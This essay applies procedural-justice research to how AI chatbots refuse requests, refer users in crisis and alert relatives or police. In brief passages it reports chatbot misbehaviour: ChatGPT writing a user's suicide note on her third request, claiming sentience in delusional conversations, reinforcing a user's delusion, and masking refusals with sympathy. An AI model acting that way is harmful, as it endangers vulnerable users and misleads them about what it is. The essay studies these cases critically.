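Suppose two drivers have the same conversation with the same officer. One grew up trusting the police and remembers the officer as polite, while the other expected trouble and remembers him as cold. If the first driver also breaks fewer laws, a survey will show a link between politeness and compliance even though the officer treated both alike. Someone's upbringing, neighbourhood or temperament could affect both their opinion of the police and their behaviour. A police chief also can't learn from a survey of opinions whether changing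 what officers do would change what people think.

Tyler replied that critics were rushing to judgement and should also count experiments on fair procedures in other settings, such as workplaces, and studies that follow the same people over time. He thought it would be strange if people cared about fair treatment from judges and managers but not from the police.

Tyler's reply argues convincingly that how people are treated affects how they feel. In randomized experiments, students who could speak after a final decision rated the procedure as fairer, as did Queensland drivers who got the longer script. Nagin and Telep are more convincing about compliance. The Queensland effect on compliance was tiny and self-reported, and it concerned obeying an officer during a breath test, which nearly everyone does. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* examines the argument that police reform should make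 procedural justice a central priority because it generates trust, cooperation and deference. It considers the moral logic of that argument separately from the evidence.

A chatbot company therefore has reason to expect that a respectful refusal will hurt the student less, but no reason to expect that it will get her to ring a crisis line. Respect is still worthwhile even if it doesn't change what she does, because an insult would harm her for no benefit.

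### The same words from a person and a machine

In all of these trials, the respectful words came from a person. Ben Bradford, who had worked on the Scottish trial, later tested what happens when people think the words come from a machine. In *To whom am I speaking?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025), people in Britain read an online chat in which a woman called Jane reports a crime to the police. The crime was either graffiti or a burglary, and the police either promised to send an officer or just recorded the details. Half the participants read that Jane was talking to a person called Robin, and half to a chatbot called Bobbybot. The conversations were otherwise identical.

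Participants thought Robin had treated Jane more fairly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows the estimated average fairness scores, where 0 is the average for all participants and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Crime | Human operator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Burglary | 0.00 | −0.31 |

They also thought Robin explained the decision more clearly and was more likely to have based it on the facts. Bobbybot used the same words, so the wording can't explain the difference. The researchers had expected people to see the machine as more neutral.

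The paper is inconsistent about respect. Its abstract reports no significant difference in how people judged the operators' manner or neutrality, but Robin did better on the fairness scale, which combined questions about respect, impartiality and listening. The safest reading is that the human label improved people's overall impression, though it is unclear which element it affected most.

The measured gap may also be somewhat too large. The researchers excluded the one in five people assigned to Robin who thought Jane was talking to a machine. If the conversation seemed mechanical to them, excluding them would have raised Robin's score. No one had to be excluded from the other group. The name Bobbybot may also have lowered the chatbot's score.

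Whatever the exact size of the gap between chatbot and human operator, promising to send an officer had a larger effect. It raised the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.43, compared with 0.27 for having a human operator. Participants who thought the process was fair also thought the outcome was fair, and this link was about as strong with the chatbot as with the person. Bradford and colleagues conclude that people notice procedural justice in a machine, but that the machine starts "from a lower base".

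These participants were imagining how Jane would feel, and neither operator refused her anything. The student has also chosen to talk to a chatbot, perhaps because she fears what a person would think of her, so she may mind the machine less than a volunteer reading about Jane would.

### When people accept a machine's decision

People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. Bradford and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people thought software and human managers were equally fair and trustworthy at scheduling shifts, but thought the software was less fair at hiring. They also cite a study of airport security in which technology made the process seem fairer. The Reddit studies of removed posts also did not find that explanations worked less well when they came from bots.

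A plausible explanation is that people accept a machine when they mainly want a rule applied correctly, but want a person when the decision involves judging them. Someone who breaks a rule about post titles may be glad that no moderator has formed an opinion of them. The student has just told the chatbot about the worst week of her life, so she may want someone to respond to her as a person.

But the crime-reporting study doesn't fully fit this explanation. Participants preferred Robin about as strongly for graffiti as for burglary, even though they read that the burglary had upset Jane more. Either seriousness matters less than the earlier research suggested, or reading about someone else's burglary isn't upsetting enough to test the explanation.

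Experiments on empathy come closer to the student's situation, because participants received replies about their own problems. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent them a reply written by either a person or a chatbot. They also varied who the participants thought had written it. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

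Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar penalty in 2025 across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings or care. Participants also thought less of a reply labeled as human-written when they suspected that AI had been involved.

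A chatbot's wording therefore gives it an advantage, but being a machine puts it at a disadvantage, and it can't honestly hide that it is one.

### What a chatbot's respect could mean to a user

On the relational account, people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are valued members of a group. A police officer can give that sign because he speaks for the community and usually belongs to it. A language model, however, belongs to no community that could include or exclude the student, so it isn't clear what she could learn about her standing from its courtesy. Bradford and colleagues add that being respected may require someone who can recognise another person's worth, and many people doubt that a machine can do so.

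Whether a chatbot can respect people may not matter if people respond to computers socially without thinking about what a computer is. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that they do, and the ball-tossing experiments with software players support this. On this view, a curt refusal hurts the student and a considerate one comforts her, even if she would say that a chatbot can't respect people. But this automatic reaction may not last once she thinks about it. She might feel better when she reads a considerate reply, then feel foolish about it an hour later.

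She might also see the respect as coming from the company. A police chatbot represents the police, and Bradford and colleagues suggest that people who report a crime are partly looking for confirmation of their status and worth in society, perhaps even when a machine takes the report. This explanation makes most sense when the chatbot is run by an institution the user belongs to. If the student's own university ran it, she could take a dismissive reply as a sign that the university had given up on her too. A general chatbot mostly represents a business she is a customer of, so polite wording might matter less than how the business behaves, for example whether a person answers her complaint.

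Or she might dismiss the courtesy as scripted. A driver can see that a police officer who listens for ten minutes at the roadside is giving up time to do so. A chatbot gives up nothing by being patient, and the user knows that it would say much the same to anyone. The lower ratings for Bobbybot suggest that people do give less weight to respect from a machine, but they don't dismiss it entirely, since they still distinguished between fairer and less fair treatment.

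The same user could have all three reactions. But if users are going to discount some of the courtesy, a company should rely on the parts that are hardest to dismiss. "You've failed your final year and you haven't told anyone yet" could only be a reply to her and lets her check that the chatbot has understood, whereas "I'm so sorry you're going through this" would fit almost any conversation. The chatbot can then use what she said to change the help it offers, which is better evidence of attention than any phrase about listening.

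### Warmth that costs trust

A company could try to make up for the machine's lower starting point by adding warmth, but this is risky if the warmth is misleading.

Kindness can hide a refusal. If the chatbot answers the student's request for a letter with a kind paragraph about how much her brother must mean to her, but never says that it won't write the letter, she may wait for it, ask again, and get another kind paragraph. Once she realises what is happening, she has reason to see the earlier sympathy as a way of putting her off. The woman in Tang and colleagues' study who preferred hard refusals had learned to distrust soft ones for this reason.

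In trying to be warm, a chatbot can also claim feelings it may not have. "It breaks my heart to read this" is normal from a friend, but from a chatbot it is at best an unverifiable claim. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that it may also be ineffective, because claims to share someone's feelings were among those that lost the most effect when people knew the source.

In 2023, the peer-support service Koko let its volunteers use GPT-3 to draft messages to people seeking help. According to its co-founder Rob Morris, people rated these messages more highly than those that volunteers wrote alone, but the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them. Morris said simulated empathy felt weird and empty. His account is anecdotal and gives few details, but it fits the experiments.

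A user who believes the claim may be worse off than one who sees through it. In the logs of delusional conversations, a chatbot's claims of sentience predicted longer conversations. If the student comes to think the chatbot loves her, she could feel betrayed by a refusal, and she may see less reason to tell her brother anything.

The chatbot can avoid these claims and still be warm by describing her situation instead of its own emotions. For example, "That is a lot to have kept to yourself all week" is true whether or not the chatbot feels anything. The same reply can say plainly that it won't write the letter. The chatbot doesn't need to remind her in every message that she is talking to software, but if she asks whether it cares about her, it should answer honestly, even if she is hoping for a yes. It could tell her that it isn't a person and can't care about her as her brother does, but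 that what she wrote is serious and it will keep helping her work out how to tell him.

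## Do the findings hold for people in a mental-health crisis?

The Queensland drivers and the Reddit users whose posts were removed faced only a delay or a disappointment. The student may be suicidal, and the man who hears messages from newsreaders may be psychotic. Someone in that state might be too frightened or exhausted to care whether a decision was fair. Psychiatric hospital admission is the best test of this, because the patients are very ill and many of them don't want to be admitted.

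### How the MacArthur study measured coercion

In the 1990s, a research network set up by the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, interviewed patients about how they came to be in hospital. The network was studying perceived coercion, which is how far a person feels that a decision about them was forced. This often differs from their legal status. *Exploring Patients’ Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* cites a 2012 review in which about a quarter of legally detained patients did not feel coerced, and about a quarter of voluntary patients did.

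*Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) sets out the four questions interviewers asked about coercion and the four they asked about procedural justice.

| Perceived coercion | Procedural justice |
|---|---|
| Did your wishes or other people's have more influence? | How seriously did people consider what you had to say? |
| How much control did you have? | How much chance did you have to say everything you wanted? |
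| Did you choose, or did someone make you? | How fair was the process? |
| How free did you feel to do what you wanted? | How satisfied were you with how people treated you? |

*Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission* (Lidz, Hoge and colleagues, 1995) draws on interviews with 157 patients within 48 hours of their arrival at a state hospital in rural Virginia or a community hospital in Pennsylvania. Courts or doctors had committed 42% of them involuntarily. Patients felt more coerced if they were there involuntarily or had faced threats or force, and less coerced if they thought the process had been fair. Perceived fairness was the only factor linked to perceived coercion at both hospitals and among both voluntary and involuntary patients.

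The involuntary patients are the most relevant here because they were admitted against their wishes. Those who thought people had listened to them and treated them fairly still felt less forced. Later research mostly supports this finding. Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, reviewed 143 publications and found the same link in many of them. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes research by McKenna and colleagues in which patients in both ordinary and forensic hospitals felt less coerced if they had been able to speak and thought that staff took their views seriously.

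### Persuasion, orders and threats

In a later part of the MacArthur study, researchers tried to establish what people had actually done to get patients into hospital. They interviewed the patient, the admitting clinician and often a relative or friend, and read the medical record. Coders combined these accounts for 171 admissions and judged which of nine kinds of pressure had occurred.

Persuasion was the most common kind of pressure, and it didn't make patients feel coerced. But 49% of the patients had faced orders, threats, a show of force, legal force or physical force, and most of these were strongly linked to feeling coerced. The table applies five of the coders' nine categories to things a chatbot might say.

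| Pressure | What it meant at admission | What a chatbot might say | Link with feeling coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Reasoning with the patient or appealing to them | "A counsellor could stay on the line with you tonight." | None found |
| Asking a preference | Asking what the patient wanted to do | "Would you rather ring someone or text?" | None found |
| Order | Telling the patient they had to do something | "You must call the crisis line now." | Strong |
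| Threat | Promising something bad if the patient refused | "If you won't call, I'll end this conversation." | Strong |
| Show of force | Making it plain that force was available | "I can have the police sent to you." | Strong |

A few words can therefore change a referral from persuasion into an order. Warnings are harder to separate from threats, because a warning before an ending gives the user a chance to change course, which also makes it a threat in the coders' sense. A company can at least avoid making the conversation conditional on the user accepting help, since someone who is afraid to call would then lose the chatbot as well.

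Lessard-Deschênes and colleagues also found one study that linked persuasion to higher perceived coercion. Silva, Bachelard and colleagues (2023), in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, add that patients may hear advice as a threat when the setting is stressful or coercive. If a chatbot repeats the crisis line after ten refusals, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did for Nepal and colleagues, the repetition may have stopped being persuasion long before the tenth refusal.

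People can choose to start gently. Among patients at the Pennsylvania hospital who faced orders, threats or similar pressure, 93% had also been approached with persuasion or another mild method, compared with 61% in Virginia. The researchers concluded that local habits shape how people use pressure, and that those habits can change.

### Mental-health courts

A mental-health court handles criminal cases against people with a mental illness and tries to move them from jail into treatment. The one in Broward County, Florida, attracted early interest from coercion researchers, including Poythress, Petrila and colleagues (2002) in *Perceived Coercion and Procedural Justice in the Broward Mental Health Court*. Researchers who observed its hearings for *Clinical Outcomes of Defendants in Mental Health Court* thought its informality and dialogue with defendants favoured procedural justice.

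The county gave the court no new money for treatment, so the court had to send people to existing clinics. A defendant could have a considerate hearing and then get whatever care was available. A chatbot's referral is also limited by the quality of the service it sends the user to.

*Mental Health Court and Assisted Outpatient Treatment* (2014) compared 35 graduates of a mental-health court with 17 people who had been under court orders to accept treatment in the community. The graduates felt less coerced and thought the judge had treated them more fairly. This is weak evidence for the court's methods, because the groups were small and the court group included only people who had completed the programme. Those who felt the judge was unfair may have dropped out.

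### Police encounters

In *What Influences Perceptions of Procedural Justice Among People with Mental Illness*, Livingston, Desmarais and colleagues (2013) studied 60 people in Vancouver who reported a diagnosis of a psychotic or bipolar disorder. Interviewers who had experienced severe mental illness themselves asked the participants about their latest contact with the police. Participants rated the officers' fairness at an average of 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4, and 82% gave a score above the midpoint.

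Seventeen of the encounters took place during a mental-health crisis, and people rated these as fairer than the others. This suggests that people in crisis notice decent treatment. Crisis calls may also seem fairer because the officers had come to help rather than to question a suspect.

Fairness ratings depended mostly on what happened in the encounter. A person's sex, birthplace, time in jail and earlier experiences of the police no longer predicted the ratings once the researchers took account of coercion, threats, arrest and whether there was a crisis. These four factors explained about 78% of the differences in ratings. That figure overstates the support for the theory, though, because the same person rated both the coercion and the fairness, sometimes years later, and someone who remembers an officer as a bully will rate him badly on both.

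Low expectations can also inflate ratings. *Mental health and routine police work* (Webber, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study in which people with mental illness expected the police to mistreat them, and counted it as a good outcome when officers didn't. Similarly, a chatbot user who has had several curt refusals might rate a mediocre one highly.

Kind treatment does not always make up for a decision that seems wrong. In a small Australian study that Webber and colleagues review, people who had not been violent thought detention was harsh even when the officers were gentle. British interviewees who had been held in police cells said it made them feel like criminals. Yet in another British study, only three of 37 people thought the police had been wrong to use their mental-health powers, and some described detention as both lifesaving and traumatic. Only ten of the 63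 studies in the review focused on people with mental illness or their carers, and about half had only police officers as participants.

Amy Watson and Beth Angell's study of 152 people with mental illness who had met the police is more troubling for the theory. Those who felt fairly treated were generally more cooperative, but Livingston and colleagues report that this link disappeared among people who felt strongly stigmatised because of their illness. If the student is deeply ashamed of how she feels, a fair refusal might help her less than the general research predicts.

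### What these studies can't establish

Nobody randomly assigned these patients to considerate or careless admissions. A patient who shouts and refuses to go in may get less conversation and more force, so resistance could explain both the low fairness rating and the feeling of coercion. The questions about fairness and coercion also overlap, since someone who had no chance to speak will probably say they had little control. In one experiment, researchers randomly varied how officers treated a person in crisis, but the participants were onlookers who read about the encounter in a written story and judged it.

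Illness might distort the ratings too. Someone with paranoid beliefs could see an ordinary admission as a plot. Most of the studies that Lessard-Deschênes and colleagues reviewed found no link between symptom severity and perceived coercion, although several found one. Patients who didn't recognise that they were ill tended to feel more coerced.

The best answer to this worry comes from Gardner and colleagues, who interviewed 270 patients again a few weeks after discharge, when most were presumably less ill. On average, the patients' ratings of coercion and fairness had hardly changed. If symptoms had badly distorted the first answers, the ratings should have changed as patients recovered.

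The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that patients gave high ratings out of gratitude. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 later said they had needed it. The share was 44% among those who felt coerced and 72% among those who didn't. But patients didn't come to feel better about how they had been admitted, and the researchers saw little sign that those who felt coerced were thankful. A company shouldn't assume that a user it has pushed into getting help will thank it later, even if the user needed the help.

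The evidence is weakest on how people behave afterwards. In *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment*, Rain and colleagues (2003) used data on 825 patients aged 18 to 40 from three American cities. Patients who had felt highly coerced at admission were as likely as the others to say, at each of five interviews over the following year, that they took their medication and went to their appointments.

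The patients reported their own adherence, and some may have exaggerated it. An earlier study of 59 patients did find that those who felt coerced were less likely to take medication or use services. *Perceived Coercion Plays Small Role in Jail-Diversion Decisions* describes research on people whom courts had moved from jail into treatment. Perceived coercion again had no link with the use of services a year later, but the researchers had lost touch with 56% of the participants. Lessard-Deschênes and colleagues found studies with conflicting results.

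So there is little reason to think that making a person feel less coerced will get them to accept more help. Rain and colleagues didn't measure the effect of fair treatment itself, which might work in some other way, but a company that relied on that would be guessing. Avoiding coercion may still matter for other reasons, because Silva and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt more coerced at admission were at higher risk of attempting suicide after discharge. That too is a correlation, and the patients who resisted most may already have been in the most danger.

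Another difference is that a hospital admission imposes something on the patient, while a chatbot's refusal withholds something from the user. The studies are therefore a better guide to referrals and account blocks than to a refusal to write a letter.

### A suicidal user

The findings on respect and voice seem most likely to hold in a crisis, since even patients ill enough to be detained felt less coerced when they were treated with respect and could give their views. Giving reasons probably matters too. Lessard-Deschênes and colleagues report that patients who knew more about their involuntary admission felt less coerced. But they also describe patients who were given information and options and still felt pushed into hospital because they had too little time to decide.

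More explanation therefore does not replace time, and a long explanation may be hard to take in at two in the morning. A chatbot could give the student one reason and one question: "I won't write the letter, because it could make tonight more dangerous for you. Are you safe right now?" It can explain further if she asks. This is a judgement, because nobody appears to have tested how long an explanation should be for someone who is suicidal.

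Procedural justice researchers usually put voice before the decision, but that order may also need to change with a suicidal user. The company has already decided about the letter, and the chatbot needs to ask about immediate danger before it asks for the whole story of her week. She can still have a say in whatever is still undecided, such as whom to contact and what to tell them.

The chatbot shouldn't assume a user in crisis will resist help. In Gardner and colleagues' study, 76% of patients said at admission that they needed to be in hospital, and patients with mood disorders such as depression were especially likely to say so. Hospital patients aren't typical of people who write to a chatbot, but many chatbot users may also want help and only need it to feel like their own choice.

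### A user with delusions

Voice, the chance to give one's own account, is riskier for a man who believes that newsreaders are speaking to him. If the chatbot asks what they told him tonight, it will have treated the belief as true, and he will add to it. If it refuses to discuss the subject at all, he may decide that it is hiding something.

The chatbot can instead ask how the belief is affecting him. Questions like "How long have you been awake?" and "What's frightening you most right now?" let him speak without inviting more detail about the broadcasts. It can also disagree once, briefly, by saying "I don't think the newsreaders are talking to you, but I can tell this is frightening, and you haven't slept." It should then use its own plain words for what he describes, since borrowing his vocabulary could reinforce the delusion, as GPT-5 apparently did in the *LLM Spirals of Delusion* audit.

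Not everything he says is a symptom. Webber and colleagues describe a British study in which people with mental illness who reported crimes said the police often disbelieved them because of their illness. If the man writes that his landlord has been letting himself into the flat, that may be true, and the chatbot should help him as it would anyone else.

The explanation "Our system flagged your messages" is honest, but it confirms the fear of a man who thinks he is being watched. The chatbot could first explain the purpose of its refusal, for example that it won't help him answer the broadcasts because answering them is keeping him awake. If he asks whether software checks his messages, the chatbot has to tell him the truth. The hardest part is convincing him that its motives are trustworthy, because his suspicion may be part of the illness, and no wording is likely to overcome it every time.

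### A very young user

The evidence hardly covers children, so a company that applies these findings to a 13-year-old is extrapolating. Lidz and colleagues interviewed people aged 17 and over, Livingston and colleagues set the minimum age at 19, and both recent reviews included only adults.

Some changes for children seem sensible anyway. A 13-year-old may not know what "crisis service" means, or may think the chatbot is refusing because she is in trouble. Hearing "You haven't done anything wrong" might matter more to her than the reason for the rule. Adults already make many decisions for her, so an unrestricted choice about whether to get help could be more than she can manage. But she may well be able to say which adult would be easiest to tell. The chatbot shouldn't assume this is a parent, since she may be afraid of a parent.

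## When another person is told: alerts to relatives, crisis services and police

The student has told nobody in her life that she failed her final year, and she may want to keep it that way. If the company behind the chatbot warns her brother that she could be suicidal, it overrides that wish, much as a refusal overrides her request for the letter. She can get around a refusal by asking another chatbot, but a warning is harder to undo because her brother will still know what he was told. But he may be the only person who could reach her before morning.

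### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name one person whom the company may alert if the user seems suicidal. The table applies the steps in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) to the student, assuming she named her brother last autumn, when nothing was wrong.

| Step | What happens | Voice, explanation and respect |
|---|---|---|
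| Opt-in | She names her brother in her settings | Voice, because she decides whether OpenAI may alert anyone, and whom |
| Acceptance | He reads what the role involves and has a week to accept | Explanation and respect for him, because he can decline |
| Detection | Software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | None |
| Notice | ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may alert her brother, and suggests ways to start the conversation with him herself | Explanation, and a chance to tell him first |
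| Human review | Trained reviewers assess the conversation, with a target of under an hour | Some respect, because a person considers her case, but no voice |
| Alert | Her brother gets a short message with the general reason, asking him to check in | Respect for her privacy, because he sees nothing she wrote |

Asking in advance is the best part of this design. The student decides while she is well, picks the person herself and can remove him whenever she likes. Having a say seems to make hospital patients feel less coerced, and it may do the same for her. The notice matters too. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers won't see a conversation under this feature unless ChatGPT has first told the user about the possible alert.

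The process is weakest in the hour between the notice and the alert. OpenAI describes no way for the student to answer the reviewer, stop a mistaken alert or correct one afterwards, and the help page provides only for general feedback. OpenAI also doesn't promise to tell her which messages caused concern or whether the alert was sent. If she had been drafting a scene for a novel, her brother might ring, distressed, before she could explain.

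OpenAI lets people appeal account bans, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). An appeal that took days would be useless here, but the notice could include a box where the student writes a sentence or two to the reviewer. The reviewer wouldn't have to believe her, since someone determined to die might well claim to be fine. If OpenAI later found it had made a mistake, it could also tell her brother.

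Keeping the alert short protects her privacy, but her brother can't tell from it whether she made one bleak remark or described a plan. OpenAI's sample alert warns that its systems may have misread the conversation, and advises him to call the emergency services if he fears for her immediate safety. If he lives 200 miles away and she doesn't pick up, he probably will. The police could then come to her door, though she agreed only to let OpenAI tell her brother.

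Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the feature was a small step in the right direction. A user can avoid it by opening another account, and could become more distressed if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation. Wilcox would like a trained person to join the conversation instead. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people have named a contact or how many alerts have gone out.

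### What Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had not told her therapist. NPR reports that she used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and that the log of the conversations runs to nearly 1,800 pages. She was living with her parents, who had helped her find a human therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression.

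ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the 988 number. It twice refused to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. She died in February 2025, and her family found out about the conversations months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, argues that the chatbot kept her from opening up to anyone else. Reiley thinks that without it, her daughter would have told her friend, her therapist or her parents more about her distress, and might still be alive.

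Reiley may be right, but nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done without the chatbot. Reiley also believes that her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and shame might have kept her silent anyway. There is better evidence that ChatGPT handled Rottenberg's disclosure badly. It mostly gave her lists of advice. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that someone needed to explore why Rottenberg was reluctant to tell her therapist.

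Trusted Contact arrived 15 months after her death, and it might not have helped her. She would have had to name a contact while hiding her state of mind from everyone. Some people might do that during a good month, but a person who feels that much shame may never do so. An opt-in alert respects the user's wishes, so it will miss some of the people who hide the most.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI sends similar alerts about teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The parent can't read the conversations, but if software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

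A teenager has less choice than an adult over who is told, because the alert goes to the linked parent. That could be dangerous if the teenager's distress comes from what happens at home. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a feature that would let teenagers name an emergency contact, with parental oversight. This would give teenagers some voice, though the parent causing the distress might also oversee the choice.

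According to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in September 2025 that it would be very reasonable for the company to contact the authorities about minors whose parents it couldn't reach. He said the policy wasn't final.

Google appears to be building parental alerts for its chatbot, Gemini. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) report finding unreleased text in an update to the Google app. The text is a notice to the child that safety notifications are on and that a parent will be told about any chats related to self-harm. They wonder whether the alerts would stop teenagers from mentioning their struggles at all, which would leave parents knowing even less.

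Google could avoid that effect by hiding the alerts, but a teenager who discovered them after confiding in Gemini would have good reason to feel betrayed, and might never confide in a chatbot again. Telling her beforehand is fairer. A gentler notice might reduce the effect, for example by explaining that Gemini will help her decide what to say to her parent.

Character.AI instead stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, which leaves it with fewer conversations to alert parents about. The companies took all of these steps voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should have a legal duty of care, rather than relying on voluntary commitments.

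### When a company tells the police

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to other people. In August 2025 it said it wasn't reporting self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its April 2026 policy is to notify the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Under these policies OpenAI shouldn't send the police to the student, but it could report a distressed user who threatened someone else.

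The biggest test of this policy was a case in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at her former school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that software had detected the account and human reviewers had considered reporting it to the police. They had found no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI didn't report it.

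After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT or warned anyone, which is a reason for caution when a company proposes to protect people by banning a user.

In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Survivors sued in September, alleging that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The province sued later that month.

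Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) cites reporting that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province can't check this against the shooter's conversations because, according to its attorney general, OpenAI has refused to hand them over (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

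The lawsuits may show what OpenAI knew about this account, but they are less likely to show how many other accounts looked just as alarming that June and belonged to people who hurt nobody. Without that number, it is hard to say whether a lower threshold for reporting would have been wise or only seems wise in hindsight. A company also has reason to report too much, because it has more to fear from one missed killer than from many needless police visits.

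According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because people find it distressing when, for example, the police turn up at their home.

The company has nevertheless loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider the danger imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown.

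OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful figure it could include is the share of reports to the police in which officers found no danger.

At least one report from OpenAI to the FBI has led to a plea deal without a conviction. A 25-year-old man in Florida began confiding in ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026 and later threatened in his messages to kill his former girlfriend. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article citing USA Today, reports that OpenAI told the FBI. When police checked on the woman, she had screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly. Police arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

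Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the screenshots confirmed that he was already frightening a real person. A company that sees only the conversation seldom has evidence like that. He had started by talking about heartbreak, so the case also shows that a person in distress can be a danger to others.

Anthropic has given itself broad discretion to share conversations. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, explains that from July 2026 the company may disclose personal data to the authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The critic objects that the company needs only a good-faith belief instead of a warrant. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts.

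The clause on preventing serious harm could cover a suicidal user as well as a violent one. But it permits disclosure without requiring it, and it gives the user none of the choices that Trusted Contact offers.

### When crisis lines send help without consent

Crisis lines have had to decide whether to alert someone else for much longer than chatbot companies have. The 988 line's administrator sets out its rule in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024). Counsellors must first try to calm the person and agree on a safety plan. They contact the emergency services only as a last resort, if somebody at imminent risk can't or won't act to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is under way.

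How often this happens depends heavily on which calls one counts. Drapeau reviews three studies by Madelyn Gould and colleagues alongside the line's own records.

| Source | Calls counted | Calls involving emergency services |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues, 2007 | 1,085 callers at risk of suicide | 12.6% |
| Gould and colleagues, 2016 | 491 callers at imminent risk | 19.1% with the caller's cooperation, 24.6% without |
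| Gould and colleagues, 2022 | 172 calls by a third party about someone at imminent risk | 58.1% |
| Lifeline records, October 2019 to September 2023 | 1,968,317 calls of all kinds | 2.0% |

The 988 line usually quotes the lowest figure, 2% of all calls. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, objects that many people call about other problems, and that only about 20% of callers in earlier data wanted to discuss suicidal feelings. If almost all dispatches concerned those callers, a 2% dispatch rate across all calls would mean a rate of about 10% for suicidal callers, close to Gould and colleagues' 2007 result. Both figures can be right, but the higher one is more relevant to a suicidal person deciding whether to call.

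In the same Lifeline records, counsellors sent help without the caller's consent on 16,402 calls, about one in 120, and with consent on slightly more. CBS News reports that the records don't show how many of the involuntary dispatches brought police and how many brought paramedics.

A brother who gets a Trusted Contact alert and rings 988 would be making a third-party call. Emergency services became involved in more than half of those calls. The caller may not be with the person and may know little about the situation, so the counsellor has less chance to agree on a gentler response. An alert that looks mild when OpenAI sends it could therefore lead to a forced intervention.

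Crisis lines have also erred by doing too little. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, researchers listened in on calls to crisis centres. In 33 calls a suicide attempt was already under way, but counsellors sent help in only six of them. In response, the Lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk.

The share of calls that led to an emergency dispatch also differed between centres, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% in 2007 records from four of them. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but a gap this wide suggests that a caller's treatment depended partly on which centre answered. Such inconsistency is a failure of neutrality, and a company could reduce it by applying a single written standard.

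Gould and colleagues' studies can't show whether forced interventions save lives. Counsellors filled in the forms themselves, and their judgement that a caller was at imminent risk is hard to verify. Researchers also can't tell from what happened on a call who would have died without help. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued that suicide risk changes from minute to minute and that any prediction of imminent suicide is therefore "illusory".

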